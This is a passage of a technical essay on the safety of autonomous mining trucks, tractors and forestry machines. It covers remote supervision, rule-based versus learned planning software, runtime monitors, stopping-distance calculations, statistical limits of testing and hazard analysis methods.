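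A controller's most important skill may be judging what a wet road or a crowded loading area is like from a few clues on a screen. Many early controllers could draw on years in the pit. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that limited field experience can hinder rapport with crews, and it probably also makes crews' reports harder to judge. Bainbridge suggested having operators control the process by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. At a mine, regular days in the pit would serve a similar purpose, if there were enough staff to cover the control room.

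### Who can still prevent the harm?

De Koning proposes a method for working out how much a design can require of its supervisor. In safety standards for road vehicles, controllability means whether the driver or other people can react in time to avoid harm. De Koning (2025) explains in *Safety and Highly Automated Machinery* that she and her colleagues redefine it as something the machine and supervisor achieve together. The machine prevents harm by reacting in time, and the supervisor intervenes when a particular event requires it.

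For each hazard, an analyst assesses how well the machine perceives it, from full awareness to none, and how far the machine can respond appropriately, relative to human reaction times. Together, these assessments place the case in one of five levels of controllability. Designers can then decide what the machine must handle alone and where a person could realistically help. The method also considers how engaged the human is, according to a conference report, Hygiène & sécurité du travail's *SIAS : sécurité des systèmes industriels automatisés* (2025).

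For example, before the Wilpinjong collision, the excavator was missing from the control system, so the bulldozer did not detect it or respond to it. This was the worst combination, because only people could prevent the harm, and one of them, the remote supervisor, had 12 pictures to watch.

The system that the mine fitted afterwards alerts the supervisor when the bulldozer is 25 metres from the excavator and stops the bulldozer automatically at 20 metres. Reversing at an assumed 7 km/h, the bulldozer covers those five metres in about 2.6 seconds, so a supervisor who needs six seconds would still be reacting when the automatic stop took effect. The alert helps the supervisor understand what has happened, but the protection comes from the automatic stop. To give a supervisor a real chance of acting first, the alert would have to come at roughly 32 metres from the excavator, about 12 metres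 before the stopping point. That would cause more alerts during normal work, and supervisors might start ignoring them.

If the excavator's transmitter failed, the same bulldozer would again be unable to detect the excavator. Analysts therefore need to assess each combination of machine and hazard, including what happens when equipment breaks, instead of giving the machine a single level. A supervisor who believes the automatic stop is working may also pay less attention than one who knows the machine doesn't have one.

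Nobody has yet established that the method leads to safer machines, and de Koning herself lists its effectiveness in safety design as an open question. The method also requires the analyst to know how well the machine perceives each hazard, which is difficult for rare conditions and impossible for conditions nobody has listed. Its main value for now may be that designers must write down how many seconds they expect a person to need.

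Sometimes no arrangement of machine and supervisor is good enough with current equipment. De Koning, Minav and Ghabcheloo (2025), in *Technical design requirements of a safety reasoning module for run-time risk reduction*, studied a tree harvester that would feed logs automatically while the supervisor inspected the stems from the cab, close to the danger. Their proposed module would assess risk while the machine runs and is meant to stop the process within half a second of detecting danger, according to Tampere University's *Conceptual safety system could protect humans when working with automated machines* (2025). They found that existing hardware and software might not reduce the risk as much as they wanted. The supervisor could not make up the difference, since half a second is barely enough time to react to something expected. According to the university, many safety standards do not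 account for how hard it is for a person to step in when events move fast.

### When the machine stops and waits

Most of these difficulties disappear if the machine stops by itself in a safe place and stays there. For example, an autonomous tractor might detect something pale in the stubble, stop ten metres away and send the farmer a camera image. The object could be an empty feed bag or a child in a light-coloured coat. The farmer can enlarge the image, ask for a view from another camera, phone someone nearby or drive out to look. If the connection is slow, or the farmer takes six minutes to decide instead of six seconds, the tractor loses some working time, but the delay adds no danger because the tractor is stationary.

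At the Los Bronces copper mine in Chile, autonomous drill rigs keep working through their operators' lunch breaks and shift changes. Unless someone else watches the screens at those times, the mine cannot rely on continuous supervision for safety.

The arrangement works only if the machine detects that it needs help. A tractor that classifies a child as stubble will not send an image, just as the truck on the overwatered ramp did not request a decision on whether to slow down. Answering requests is therefore a good way to handle doubtful detections, but it does not help with missed ones.

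The farmer may also give the wrong answer. Someone who has looked at a hundred images of feed bags will be tempted to approve the next one after a glance. A front camera may miss a person who walked up behind the implement while the tractor was waiting, and a picture taken when the tractor stopped may be out of date by the time the farmer opens it. The tractor should send live views from every side before it restarts. The farmer's approval should apply only to the object in the picture, so that the tractor still stops for anything else. If the farmer doesn't answer or isn't sure, the tractor should stay where it is.

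How many machines one person can supervise depends heavily on the job. An operator who is teleoperating one bulldozer can hardly watch the others, whereas a haul truck mostly follows roads and rules that other people have set up. In one semi-autonomous bulldozer operation, a person supervises up to four machines, and operators started with two during training. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a workstation that controls three drill rigs. The figure of 25 trucks per controller comes from a single interview. These figures are staffing levels, not measured limits on what a person can do safely, and there seems to be no comparable published figure for tractors.

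A standard queueing calculation shows roughly how many tractors' requests one farmer can handle. Suppose each tractor works for an average of 20 minutes between requests, the farmer takes an average of two minutes to answer each one, and both times vary randomly. With five tractors, the farmer is busy 44% of the time and a stopped tractor waits about one minute for attention. With ten, the farmer is busy 79% of the time and the wait is three and a half minutes. With 15, the farmer is busy 96% of the time and the wait is nine minutes.

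A nine-minute wait does not directly endanger anyone, but it gives the farmer a reason to approve images too quickly. A farmer who is busy 96% of the time has little chance to drive out and check an unclear image, and every extra minute spent on one tractor keeps the others stopped for longer.

The averages also depend on requests arriving independently. Low sun or dust could stop several tractors at once, and a network failure at a mine can stop a whole fleet. If one controller needs two minutes to check each of 25 stranded trucks, the last truck waits 48 minutes for its check to begin. A mine or farm that wants careful checks therefore has to staff for such days or accept that some machines will stand idle until someone can check them.

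## Which decisions should follow written rules and which learned models?

Written rules should set the limits on what a machine may do, and learned models should handle the recognition for which nobody can write a good rule. For example, an engineer can specify the distance at which a truck must stop for a person, but nobody has managed to write a rule for recognizing a person crouching beside a wheel at dusk in blowing dust. Most working machines probably divide the job roughly this way already. The limits still depend on recognition, because the rule about stopping for people has no effect if the software classifies a person as dust.

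### Five parts of the software

Engineers usually divide a driving system into five parts. *Perception* turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, for example that a truck is 60 metres ahead. *Prediction* estimates where nearby vehicles and people will be in a few seconds. *Planning* chooses a path and a speed, and *control* turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. A *safety function* is a predefined response to one particular risk, such as stopping when a person enters a zone.

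Suppliers publish little about their software, so some of the table is inference. For example, recognising objects in camera images nearly always takes a learned model, so a truck that does this almost certainly has one.

| Part | Older haulage systems | Newer camera and LiDAR systems | What suits the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Satellite positions; size thresholds for LiDAR and radar returns | Learned recognition as well | Learned for recognising objects, conventional for measuring distance |
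| Prediction | Positions that vehicles broadcast, and their assigned paths | Learned forecasts exist, but suppliers have not confirmed that trucks use them | Conventional for vehicles in the control system, learned for everything else |
| Planning | Mapped routes and reserved paths | Mostly unpublished; learned right of way at one mine | Learned choices within conventional limits |
| Control | Feedback equations | Probably the same; learned control on experimental machines | Conventional, at least as a fallback |
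| Safety functions | Fixed rules | Fixed rules | Conventional |

Dividing the software like this lets engineers inspect each part. However, *UnsDrive* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that separately designed parts can fit together badly, and that errors build up as one part passes its results to the next. If perception places a parked grader half a metre too far to the left, planning will leave half a metre too little room on its right, however good the planning software is.

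### From mapped routes to cameras

The older design needs very little object recognition. A truck follows its mapped route and stops for any sensor return above a set size, whatever the object is. This simple rule works because people keep the roads clear and the map current. Komatsu is now automating part of the road maintenance with autonomous water trucks, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Mining giant Komatsu reaches 1,000th autonomous haul truck*.

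*Pioneering Situation Aware Autonomy and Safety*, from the German software research institute Fraunhofer IESE, says that a lack of reliability and of proof of safety limits the large-scale use of autonomous off-road machines. Thousands of driverless haul trucks are in use, but they run on prepared roads. Forestry machines usually have no such roads, so they need much more capable perception.

Newer systems aim to work with less preparation. EACON's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports more than 3,100 active trucks at 38 sites, where they regularly share loading, hauling and dumping areas with human-driven vehicles. (It also reports about 6,000 active autonomous trucks in China, far above GlobalData's 3,843, so the two probably count differently.) The company says it cut the minimum road width its trucks need by more than 20% in six months. It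 also runs trucks at a mine in Hainan where disturbances in the upper atmosphere degrade satellite positioning for several hours every day, which would stop a truck that relied on satellites alone.

Locating a truck and sensing its surroundings don't require a learned planner. A truck can find its position without satellites by matching LiDAR scans to a stored map, which is ordinary geometry. Volvo's trucks at a Norwegian limestone quarry use LiDAR, radar and cameras, according to Skillings. EACON Mining Technology advertises "360° perception", which describes where the sensors point. Neither description covers how the software chooses what to do.

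### Does a learned planner drive any working truck?

An end-to-end planner is a single learned system that turns sensor data into a path or driving commands without separately written planning rules. A vision-language planner does this with a model trained on images and text. As of October 2026, there seems to be no firm public evidence that either kind drives haul trucks in normal production.

EACON comes closest to claiming it. The company says it is "accelerating the deployment of end-to-end algorithms", but this is in its business outlook, in a passage about a next-generation design that it is still moving towards. Perhaps a few trucks already run such software, or perhaps none do. EACON does not mention vision-language planners when describing its technology. It does mention a learned model that forecasts the movements of several road users together, which came first in two public competitions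 in April and May 2026. The competitions used data from Waymo, the robotaxi company, and EACON does not say whether any mining truck runs the model.

Its competitor CiDi reported more than 1,900 trucks by mid-2026, according to Skillings. CiDi is still developing its "world model", a learned model of how a scene will change, according to Yicai Global's *UK's MMD Allies With CiDi to Bring Chinese Firm's Autonomous Haulage System*.

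UnsDrive gives a better idea of what an end-to-end planner can do in a mine. Two of its five authors work for Waytous, a Beijing company that automates mining trucks. The planner takes in camera images, LiDAR scans, the truck's motion, a navigation command and a target point. It generates several possible paths, scores them and follows the one with the highest score. Zeng and colleagues tested it alongside four existing methods, which they adapted to mining, in a simulator built from drone surveys of real mines.

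UnsDrive completed 68.56% of its simulated drives, clearly more than the next-best method's 58.27%, but nearly a third still failed. Some of those failures may have been harmless, since running out of time counts as a failure and the published totals don't separate timeouts from collisions. Zeng and colleagues name the lack of tests on physical trucks as a key limitation.

The same study shows how misleading an easier test can be. When the researchers only compared planned paths with recorded drives, without letting the planner steer, 0.19% of its three-second plans crossed an obstacle, far below the 31% failure rate. At 0.19%, a truck that replanned twice a second would make 7,200 plans an hour, and about 14 of them would cross something. The truck might correct many of these in the next plan, but once the planner steers, each small error also changes what the sensors pick up next, so errors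 can accumulate.

A working mine has used a learned system for a narrower decision, which truck goes first at an intersection. *Cooperative Right-of-Way Assignment for Autonomous Mining Trucks at Multiple Open-Pit Mine Intersections* (2026) describes the system, which assigns right of way at several intersections together. One network represents how the intersections connect, and another estimates how strongly traffic at each one affects the others. The rewards used in training also depend on results at neighbouring intersections, which discourages clearing one queue by creating another. The researchers applied the system at a large mine in Inner Mongolia and report that it was efficient.

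Right of way at an intersection is a good decision to hand to a learned model, provided that a written rule keeps the second truck out until the first has left. A poor choice then makes trucks queue for a few minutes. Without the rule, it could send two trucks into the intersection together.

### How the two kinds of software fail

A written rule fails in cases its author did not foresee. In 2019, two stranded trucks drove off during their recovery because the rule for resuming did not cover people standing beside them. Once investigators had found the gap, an engineer could read the rule, add the missing condition and expect every truck to follow it.

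But inspection has limits too. Anyone inspecting that rule could have read it before the near miss, but nobody had noticed the problem because it arose only when someone deactivated other vehicles in the system. A large control system contains thousands of rules, and reading each one doesn't reveal how they combine.

A learned model can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for. After training on many images of people, for example, it may recognise someone carrying a ladder. It can also fail without warning on inputs unlike its training data. If most of the images show workers in orange vests on dry ground, the model may miss a worker in a muddy grey raincoat and still classify the road as empty with high confidence. Novelty detection can catch some unfamiliar scenes, but it may not flag this one because raincoats are common.

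Learned models are also harder to repair. Developers can add pictures of raincoats and retrain the model, but retraining changes the whole model, so they also have to check that it still recognises the people it recognised before.

Complicated software would still have problems without learned models. De Koning lists six areas in which highly automated machines have trouble meeting safety requirements: failures while running, faulty algorithms, complex architectures, behaviour derived from data, poor integration and the limits of formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification). Only behaviour derived from data is specific to learned components.

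### A dust cloud on the haul road

Suppose a truck is travelling at 40 km/h when its LiDAR detects a dense cloud of dust. Under the older rule, the truck stops for any large enough return, so it brakes, waits a minute for the dust to settle and accelerates again. With gentle braking at 1.5 metres per second squared and acceleration at 0.3, the truck loses about 82 seconds. Four such stops an hour would take up 9% of each truck's working time, not counting delays to the trucks that queue behind it.

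False stops can reduce safety as well as production. A hard stop can start a slide on a slippery ramp, and frequent false stops put pressure on the mine to raise the threshold for stopping, which would make vehicles fail to stop for more small obstacles.

A learned classifier could tell most dust from solid objects. Suppose, using invented figures, that dust produces 1,000 returns a day across the fleet and real obstacles produce ten, and that the classifier is right 99% of the time about both. False stops fall from 1,000 a day to ten, but a vehicle also drives on towards a real obstacle once every ten days on average. Most of those obstacles would be rocks, but one could be a person. Any classifier that can cancel a stop involves the same trade between false stops and missed obstacles. The worst case is a person standing inside the dust cloud, because most of the return really is dust.

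A better arrangement is to let the classifier soften the response without cancelling it. If it reports dust, the truck slows to a speed from which it can stop within the distance that its sensors can still measure. This requires only a rearranged version of the stopping formula. With a delay of *t*, a clear distance of *D* and available braking of *a* = *g*(μ − *s*), the highest safe speed is

*v* = −*at* + √(*a*²*t*² + 2*aD*)

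For a delay of one second, that gives:

| Clear distance | Level road, μ = 0.40 | 10% downgrade, μ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 12 km/h | 6 km/h |
| 10 m | 21 km/h | 10 km/h |
| 20 m | 33 km/h | 14 km/h |
| 40 m | 51 km/h | 21 km/h |

A truck whose sensors can measure only 5 metres into the dust can drive along a level road at 12 km/h. This loses less time than stopping, and the truck doesn't have to determine whether anyone is in the dust.

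### A person behind a berm

Suppose a surveyor is standing behind the roadside berm, with only a helmet and shoulders above it. The sensor return is small, so a size threshold may filter it out along with clods and bushes. A learned detector has a better chance of spotting the surveyor because a helmet is distinctive, but the detector could still fail if its training images mostly showed whole people.

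The speed formula again helps here without the software having to recognise anything. If the software treats the space behind the berm as unknown, the truck can slow down enough to stop before reaching it. This protects someone who is standing at the far edge of the clear distance, or who steps out while the truck still has room to brake, but it can't protect someone who steps out 3 metres ahead of the truck.

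Software can work out which space is unknown by geometry. UnsDrive divides the surroundings into small cubes and traces the laser beams through them over several scans. A beam that passes through a cube, or ends in it, counts as an observation. If *n* of the last *N* scans observed a cube, then

probability that the cube is unknown = 1 − *n*/*N*

If only one of five scans reached a cube behind the berm, that cube is therefore 80% unknown. This calculation has no learned parameters, though it is part of a learned planner. Zeng and colleagues also measured how much each of their three additions to the planner contributed. The version without any of them completed 55.12% of its drives. The version that accounted for unknown space completed 63.89%, an increase of about two-thirds of the total gain.

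However, UnsDrive does not turn unknown space into a firm limit. It assigns each point on a path a risk of

*r* = *P*(obstacle) + α *P*(unknown)

where α is between 0 and 1. If α were 0.5, the cube behind the berm would add 0.4 to the risk. The planner prefers paths with less risk, but it may still choose this one if the alternatives score worse on other grounds. A person's safety should not depend on how the other paths happened to score, so it would be better to add a fixed speed limit for unknown space.

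Such a limit can't apply everywhere, because most haul roads have berms along their whole length and the trucks would have to drive slowly all day. A mine would have to reserve it for gaps, parking areas and intersections where people might appear, and keep people away from the berms elsewhere. In a forest, every trunk hides the space behind it, so a harvester has little choice but to move slowly.

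### How many hazards do detectors miss?

Kang and Seo's alarm for dangerous ground missed 40% of events in off-road tests, but those tests used a small robot driving past side slopes and undergrowth, so the result is weak evidence of how well a truck detects people. UnsDrive's figure of 0.19% comes from 89 simulated scenes and counts bad plans instead of missed objects. Mine operators still need to measure how often a truck misses a person in their own mine's dust, in the dark and behind its berms.

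It should also ask for the miss rate per encounter instead of per image. Suppose a detector misses a person in 10% of images. If the misses were independent, it would miss the same person in five successive images only once in 100,000 encounters. But someone half hidden by a berm in one image is usually half hidden in the next. If the misses share a cause, the chance of missing the person in all five images stays close to one in ten.

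Average miss rates can hide this problem. A detector that almost never misses people in the open but often misses people behind berms could still have a low average miss rate, because most test images show people in the open. The buyer needs separate results for each condition.

### Checking a plan before the machine follows it

A runtime monitor is a component that checks the machine's behaviour during operation and can override it. It lets engineers use a learned planner without having to understand every choice the planner makes. A typical design would work like this:

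1. The learned planner proposes a path and speed for the next few seconds.
2. The monitor checks the proposal against written limits. The path has to stay within the assigned path and out of closed zones, and the speed has to be within the local limit.
3. The monitor calculates whether the machine could still stop within the clear distance after following the proposal until the next check.
4. If the proposal passes, a conventional controller carries it out.
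5. If it fails, a conventional fallback controller takes over and follows a simple response that engineers tested beforehand, such as slowing down within the lane.
6. The fallback stays in charge until a defined condition allows the planner to resume, so that control doesn't switch back and forth.

The third step matters because a monitor that waits for a violation may act too late. At 40 km/h a truck covers 5.6 metres in half a second, so a monitor that checks twice a second has to intervene while the truck still has at least 5.6 metres to spare.

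Suppose the planner proposes to continue at 40 km/h with 60 metres clear ahead. On a level road with a friction coefficient of 0.40 and a one-second delay, the truck needs 27 metres to stop, so the monitor accepts the plan. On a 10% downgrade with a coefficient of 0.15, the truck needs 137 metres, so the monitor rejects it. The check does not depend on how the planner chose the speed.

But the monitor gets this right only if its friction value is correct. If its designers had assumed 0.40 everywhere, it would calculate a stopping distance of 32 metres on the wet ramp and let the truck continue. A monitor is made of written rules and can fail in the same way as any other rule. Its designers could have it assume the road is wet unless there is evidence that it is dry, but this would slow haulage.

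The fallback also needs a safe state it can still reach. A truck halfway down a slippery ramp may have none, so the monitor has to reject the plan before the truck enters the ramp.

### When the monitor misses the same hazard

If the planner and the monitor use the same list of detected objects and the list leaves out a person, both will treat the road as clear. The monitor can still detect planning errors, but not errors in the list. Speed and zone checks will not prevent a collision either if the machine stays within its speed limit and approved zone. The bulldozer that hit an excavator at the Wilpinjong coal mine was working inside its approved zone and driving towards its programmed coordinates.

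The remedy is to give the monitor a separate way to detect the hazard, but two sensors can still fail for a shared reason. Reliability engineers often describe this with a number β, the share of failures that affect both components together. If each component misses a person with probability *p*, the chance that both do is roughly

β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

If *p* is 1 in 100 and the failures share no causes, both checks miss 1 person in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, the figure rises to about 1 in 900. If all of them do, as when both checks use the same object list, it is 1 in 100, and the second check adds nothing.

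A camera and a LiDAR on the same bumper are less independent than they appear, because the same mud or dust can cover both. Radar usually gets through dust better. A tag worn by workers doesn't depend on line of sight in the same way, and it fails for different reasons, such as a flat battery. Tags suit a mine, where the operator can require them, but they don't protect a walker in a farmer's field who isn't wearing one.

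### Choosing the response

A simple monitor has only one response, usually a stop, and the slides on wet ramps suggest that may not be enough. The safety reasoning module that de Koning, Minav and Ghabcheloo proposed in 2025 would use either learned models or written rules to choose between responses. Fixed safety functions would then carry out the chosen response. De Koning's example of a safety function is a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops a machine when someone breaks them.

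On a haul road, such a module might select gradual slowing on a wet ramp and a full stop on a dry one. The safety functions for both would stay simple enough to test separately, and only the module would have to make the difficult judgement. This division is sensible, but if the module used a learned model, it could select the wrong response. One precaution would be to let the module add protection but never cancel a safety function that has already triggered. This would still not be quite enough on the wet ramp, where the safest choice may be to brake less hard.

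The target of stopping within half a second leaves little time for reasoning. A LiDAR that scans ten times a second delivers at most five scans in that time. A camera that takes two pictures a second, like the simulated ones in UnsDrive's tests, might not deliver its next picture until the half second is over. The software then has to interpret the data and select a response, and the machinery has to react.

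De Koning and her colleagues set the target for a log-feeding harvester. At an assumed feed speed of 4 metres per second, a log moves up to 2 metres in half a second. Tampere University reports that the researchers think the concept could also suit mining and construction. The same target would not suit them, though. A haul truck braking from 40 km/h on a level road needs almost three seconds to stop even with good grip, so its module would have to act much earlier, on less certain evidence.

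The module is still only a concept. The university acknowledges that someone has to build it to find out whether it is useful, so it isn't yet evidence that a machine can safely choose its own protective response.

### Learned control with a guarantee

So far, a conventional controller has carried out the plan. Heydari Shahna (2025), in *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization*, argues for letting a learned model do this too. The hydraulic and electric drives in heavy machines interact in complicated ways, which makes accurate equations for them hard to write and maintain. A neural network can learn from data how a machine moves in response to commands. Its developers can't prove what it will do in every situation, so the thesis adds mathematical safeguards instead of trying to explain the network.

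The test machine weighed 6,000 kg and steered by driving the wheels on each side at different speeds. To train the network, people gradually raised the commands to their maximum and recorded how the machine moved. In operation, the network controlled the machine while two safety layers monitored the tracking error, the difference between the commanded and actual motion. If the error passed a limit, the first layer switched to a conventional adaptive controller for the rest of the run. If the disturbance was too great for that controller as well, the second layer shut the machine down.

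The thesis defines the permitted error with a curve that tightens over time:

*E*(*t*) = (*E*₀ − *E*₁)e^(−*kt*) + *E*₁

*E*₀ is the error allowed at the start, *E*₁ the error allowed in the long run, and *k* sets how quickly the limit tightens. For example, with *E*₀ at 1 metre per second, *E*₁ at 0.2 and *k* at 2 per second, the permitted speed error falls to about 0.31 metres per second after one second. Under stated assumptions, the conventional controller's error provably shrinks at an exponential rate. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to understand the network, because the safety layers can take control away from it.

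The conventional part has good experimental support. Heydari Shahna tested a controller of the same family on a 6,650 kg hydraulic machine, on soft, uneven soil and on a steep, rocky slope covered in ice. The controller followed commands more accurately than two other advanced controllers, while a standard feedback controller of the kind common in industry could not control the machine. A fallback for heavy machinery may therefore need to be quite sophisticated, even if it contains no learned component.

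The evidence for the combination is thinner. Heydari Shahna tested it on a circular path and an S-shaped one, with and without disturbances, and reports that switching controllers kept the machine available more of the time. Those results come from a manuscript still unpublished when the thesis appeared. Tests on two paths can show that the switching works, but they cover very few of the conditions a machine would meet in a forest or a mine.

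The guarantee also assumes that disturbances stay within some bound, although the controller doesn't need that bound in advance. Heydari Shahna acknowledges that real actuators have limited force. Tyres also have limited grip. If a ramp is too slippery for the brakes to slow a truck, no controller, written or learned, can stop it.

The more basic objection is that tracking error doesn't measure whether people are in danger. If the planner sends a machine along a path where someone is standing, the machine can follow the path perfectly and hit them, and neither safety layer will respond. The guarantee covers only how accurately the machine carries out a command, so a separate component has to check whether the command is safe.

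The safety layers can also stop a machine unnecessarily. Heydari Shahna criticises an earlier version for shutting down whenever the error crossed its limit, whether or not there was danger. The fallback controller reduces shutdowns, but the last resort is still to switch the machine off. On an icy slope, that could leave a 6-tonne machine sliding with no controller.

Learned control is therefore most attractive where accuracy matters and a shutdown is harmless, such as moving a forestry crane inside a closed work area. It is less useful for a haul truck on a ramp, where the usual problem is going too fast for the available grip. A written speed limit deals with that more simply.

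## How much can testing and proof show before a machine works alone?

A mine that wants to remove the safety drivers from its trucks cannot practically show by testing alone that the trucks are safe, because dangerous failures are rare and a convincing test would take years. It therefore has to combine testing with other evidence, such as hazard analysis, simulation and mathematical proof.

### Three million hours without a failure

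Suppose dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of having none in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*), which falls to 5% when λ*n* is about 3. After *n* hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about

λ = 3/*n*

To show that its trucks have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, a mine needs 3 million hours without one. A fleet of 100 trucks that each work 6,000 hours a year would take five years to reach that total. A target ten times stricter would take fifty years. If one failure happens along the way, the mine needs about 4.7 million hours, or nearly eight years. One failure per million hours isn't a very strict target, because at that rate the same fleet would still have a dangerous failure every 20 months on average.

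Engineers claim such rates for hardware without testing it for years. This is part of functional safety, the discipline of making safety functions reliable enough for the risk they control. Its standards assign each risk a Safety Integrity Level and let engineers choose from several combinations of measures to reach it, as *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains. They can calculate the failure rate of a relay or a brake valve from records of similar parts. Software fails in any situation it handles wrongly, rather than by wearing out, so its failure rate depends on how often the site produces such situations.

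A fleet of 1,000 trucks runs for a total of 3 million hours in six months, and the largest suppliers have more trucks than that. But the formula applies only if the software, the site and the conditions can be treated as the same for every hour. The table shows how much evidence is left if they can't. It assumes that there were no failures, the software was last updated a month ago, the site has 50 of the trucks, and trucks spend 1% of their time on wet ramps.

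| Hours that count | Clean hours | Failure rate not ruled out, per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| All trucks, six months | 3,000,000 | 1 |
| All trucks, since the last update | 500,000 | 6 |
| This site only, six months | 150,000 | 20 |
| Wet ramps only, all trucks, six months | 30,000 | 100 |
| Wet ramps at this site since the update | 250 | 12,000 |

The last row is consistent with a failure every 83 hours, so it is almost worthless as evidence about the situation the mine's operators most need to know about.

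Some earlier operating hours can still count as evidence after an update. If the update only changes a display in the control room, the trucks' braking record still applies. But somebody has to justify reusing the evidence, which is hard for a learned component because retraining changes the whole model. Evidence also has to be reconsidered when the pit changes. A new ramp may be steeper or have more clay in its surface, and hours driven on the old ramp don't test those conditions.

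The mine also has to decide what counts as a failure. The truck that slid on an overwatered ramp in 2017 "operated as designed", so a count of faults would leave it out. According to *The Safety of Autonomy*, the car industry treats danger without a fault as a separate problem, called the safety of the intended functionality, which requires showing that the vehicle's normal behaviour is safe. A mine should count any event in which the truck endangered someone, even if no part or program was faulty.

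Some of this testing becomes manageable if we count encounters instead of hours. Suppose a person ends up in a truck's path once in 10,000 truck hours. If the truck fails to detect one person in 100, it will have one dangerous failure of this kind per million hours. By the same formula, 300 staged encounters without a miss are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1 in 100. At five minutes each, with a dummy in the road, these tests would take 25 hours.

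Staging encounters greatly reduces the amount of testing needed, but the encounters have to resemble real ones. Three hundred tests with a dummy standing upright in daylight show little about whether a truck will stop for a person crouching in dust. The mine also needs to know how often people end up in front of trucks, which may happen more once they start trusting the trucks to stop.

### Finding out what to test

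A hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways in which a system could cause harm. The main methods differ in where they begin:

- *Failure modes and effects analysis* begins with a component and works out what happens if it fails.
- *Fault tree analysis* begins with an accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it.
- *Hazard and operability analysis* (HAZOP) combines guide words such as "late" or "reverse" with quantities such as position or speed. "Late" and "position" prompt the engineers to consider what a truck would do if another vehicle's position arrived too late.
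- *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) begins with commands. A command can be unsafe because nobody gives it, because somebody gives it when they shouldn't, because it comes at the wrong time, or because it lasts too long or ends too soon.

STPA suits driverless trucks because an ordinary command can be dangerous even when nothing on the truck is broken, as happened in 2019 when two stranded trucks drove off during their recovery.

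In *A Safety Framework to Assess Autonomous Construction and Mining Equipment*, Brosque and Halder derive safety requirements from the possible causes of a failure. They work for SafeAI, a Californian company that converts existing trucks to run autonomously, and they apply the method to a truck at its proving ground. They trace a failure to stop for an obstacle to possible causes in the perception software, such as not checking for moving objects, and write a requirement for each cause. The perception software must identify objects 40 to 80 metres ahead, and the truck must begin a normal stop when it comes within 20 metres of an obstacle in a work zone.

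The site's speed limit is 15 miles an hour, about 24 km/h. At that speed, with a one-second delay and a friction coefficient of 0.40, a truck needs about 12 metres to stop on level ground, so 20 metres is enough. But the site also allows slopes of almost 15 degrees, where the truck would need about 25 metres even with its hardest braking, and would hit the obstacle. Work zones are probably level, so this may never arise, but someone should check. The same example also requires the truck to stay at least 20 metres from obstacles, which it can't do if it only begins to brake at 20 metres.

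Engineers distinguish between verification, showing that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation, showing that those requirements are right for the real site. If a truck is required to start braking 20 metres from an obstacle and always does, it passes verification. It could still hit a rock on a slope where it needs more than 20 metres to stop.

Hazard analysis also can't show that the list of hazards is complete. A team that has never seen a truck slide from wet ground onto dry and roll over may not think of that hazard, whichever method it uses.

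### Hazards between machines at Volvo's quarry

Some hazards don't come from any single machine, so testing each machine separately will not find them. The University of York's *SUCCESS* (2020) is the final report of a project led by Mälardalen University in Sweden, with Volvo Construction Equipment as a partner. The project dealt with Volvo's "Electric Site", a quarry where autonomous battery-powered haulers carry crushed rock while people drive the excavator and the wheel loader.

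Several people and systems influence where a hauler goes. Fleet-management software gives it a mission, and traffic-management software keeps it away from other machines. The wheel loader's driver can request a hauler and choose a new loading point from a display in the cab. Each can work properly while the combination is dangerous. For example, two haulers may head for a loading point that has room for only one, and the second may arrive too fast to stop even though its collision avoidance works. Any hauler still switched on also endangers an emergency team that comes to help an injured worker.

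The researchers tried STPA on the quarry and found that it identified hazards in the messages between machines, as expected of a method that uses a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. The diagram doesn't contain distances or shared equipment, so the method did not directly identify hazards from machines coming too close together or competing for the same resource. If the quarry adds a hauler or moves a route, the analysts also have to revisit the whole diagram and repeat the analysis. Such changes can happen from one day to the next, and the researchers expected this rework to take "huge efforts". They also used HAZOP and fault trees. HAZOP covers some of what STPA missed because "distance" can be one of its quantities.

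They then built a digital twin, a simulated copy of the site, on the simulators that Volvo uses to train operators. The report describes three runs, each with two haulers:

1. Both haulers received correct missions and completed them without a collision.
2. One hauler received a wrong path. It found another route and finished its mission late, after driving where nobody had planned for it to go. Anyone working there could have been in danger.
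3. One hauler received a different wrong path, which put it on a fast stretch of road facing the other hauler. It had collision avoidance but not enough time to brake, and the two collided.

In the third run, a wrong instruction was enough to make two haulers collide, although neither had a fault of its own. A test with one hauler would not have produced the collision. Up to three haulers could use the fast stretch at once, apparently regardless of their direction. Reserving the stretch for one hauler at a time, as haulage systems at mines do, should have prevented the collision.

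The demonstration was small, however, and used only simulated haulers. The researchers chose the wrong instructions deliberately, so the runs can't show how often such errors happen. The report also gives the speed on the fast stretches as 50 metres per second (180 km/h), presumably a mistake for 50 km/h. If the simulated haulers did travel at 180 km/h, their failure to brake in time would be weak evidence about real ones.

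The project's proposed remedies include geofences, virtual boundaries that a machine may not cross. Some are permanent, and others appear only under certain conditions, for example around a hauler that has broken down. A hauler that loses contact with the server must still keep out of the fenced areas. The University of York's project page quotes Henrik Thane, the head of an independent assessment company, who found the work useful for judging what is feasible under existing standards. The page also lists him as one of the project's investigators, so this is not an outside opinion.

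### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator can run dangerous situations as often as engineers like without putting anyone at risk. Suppose they vary ten factors, such as slope, dust, speed and the position of a person, and give each factor five values, which makes about 9.8 million combinations. At one minute each, 1,000 computers could run them all in a week, while a single truck on a test track would need more than 18 years without a break.

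Simulation results depend on how well the simulator represents the site. If its designers give wet clay too much grip, the simulated truck may stop in time on ramps where a real truck would slide. If they leave out a water cart that slows down on a curve, the simulation won't test how the truck responds to one.

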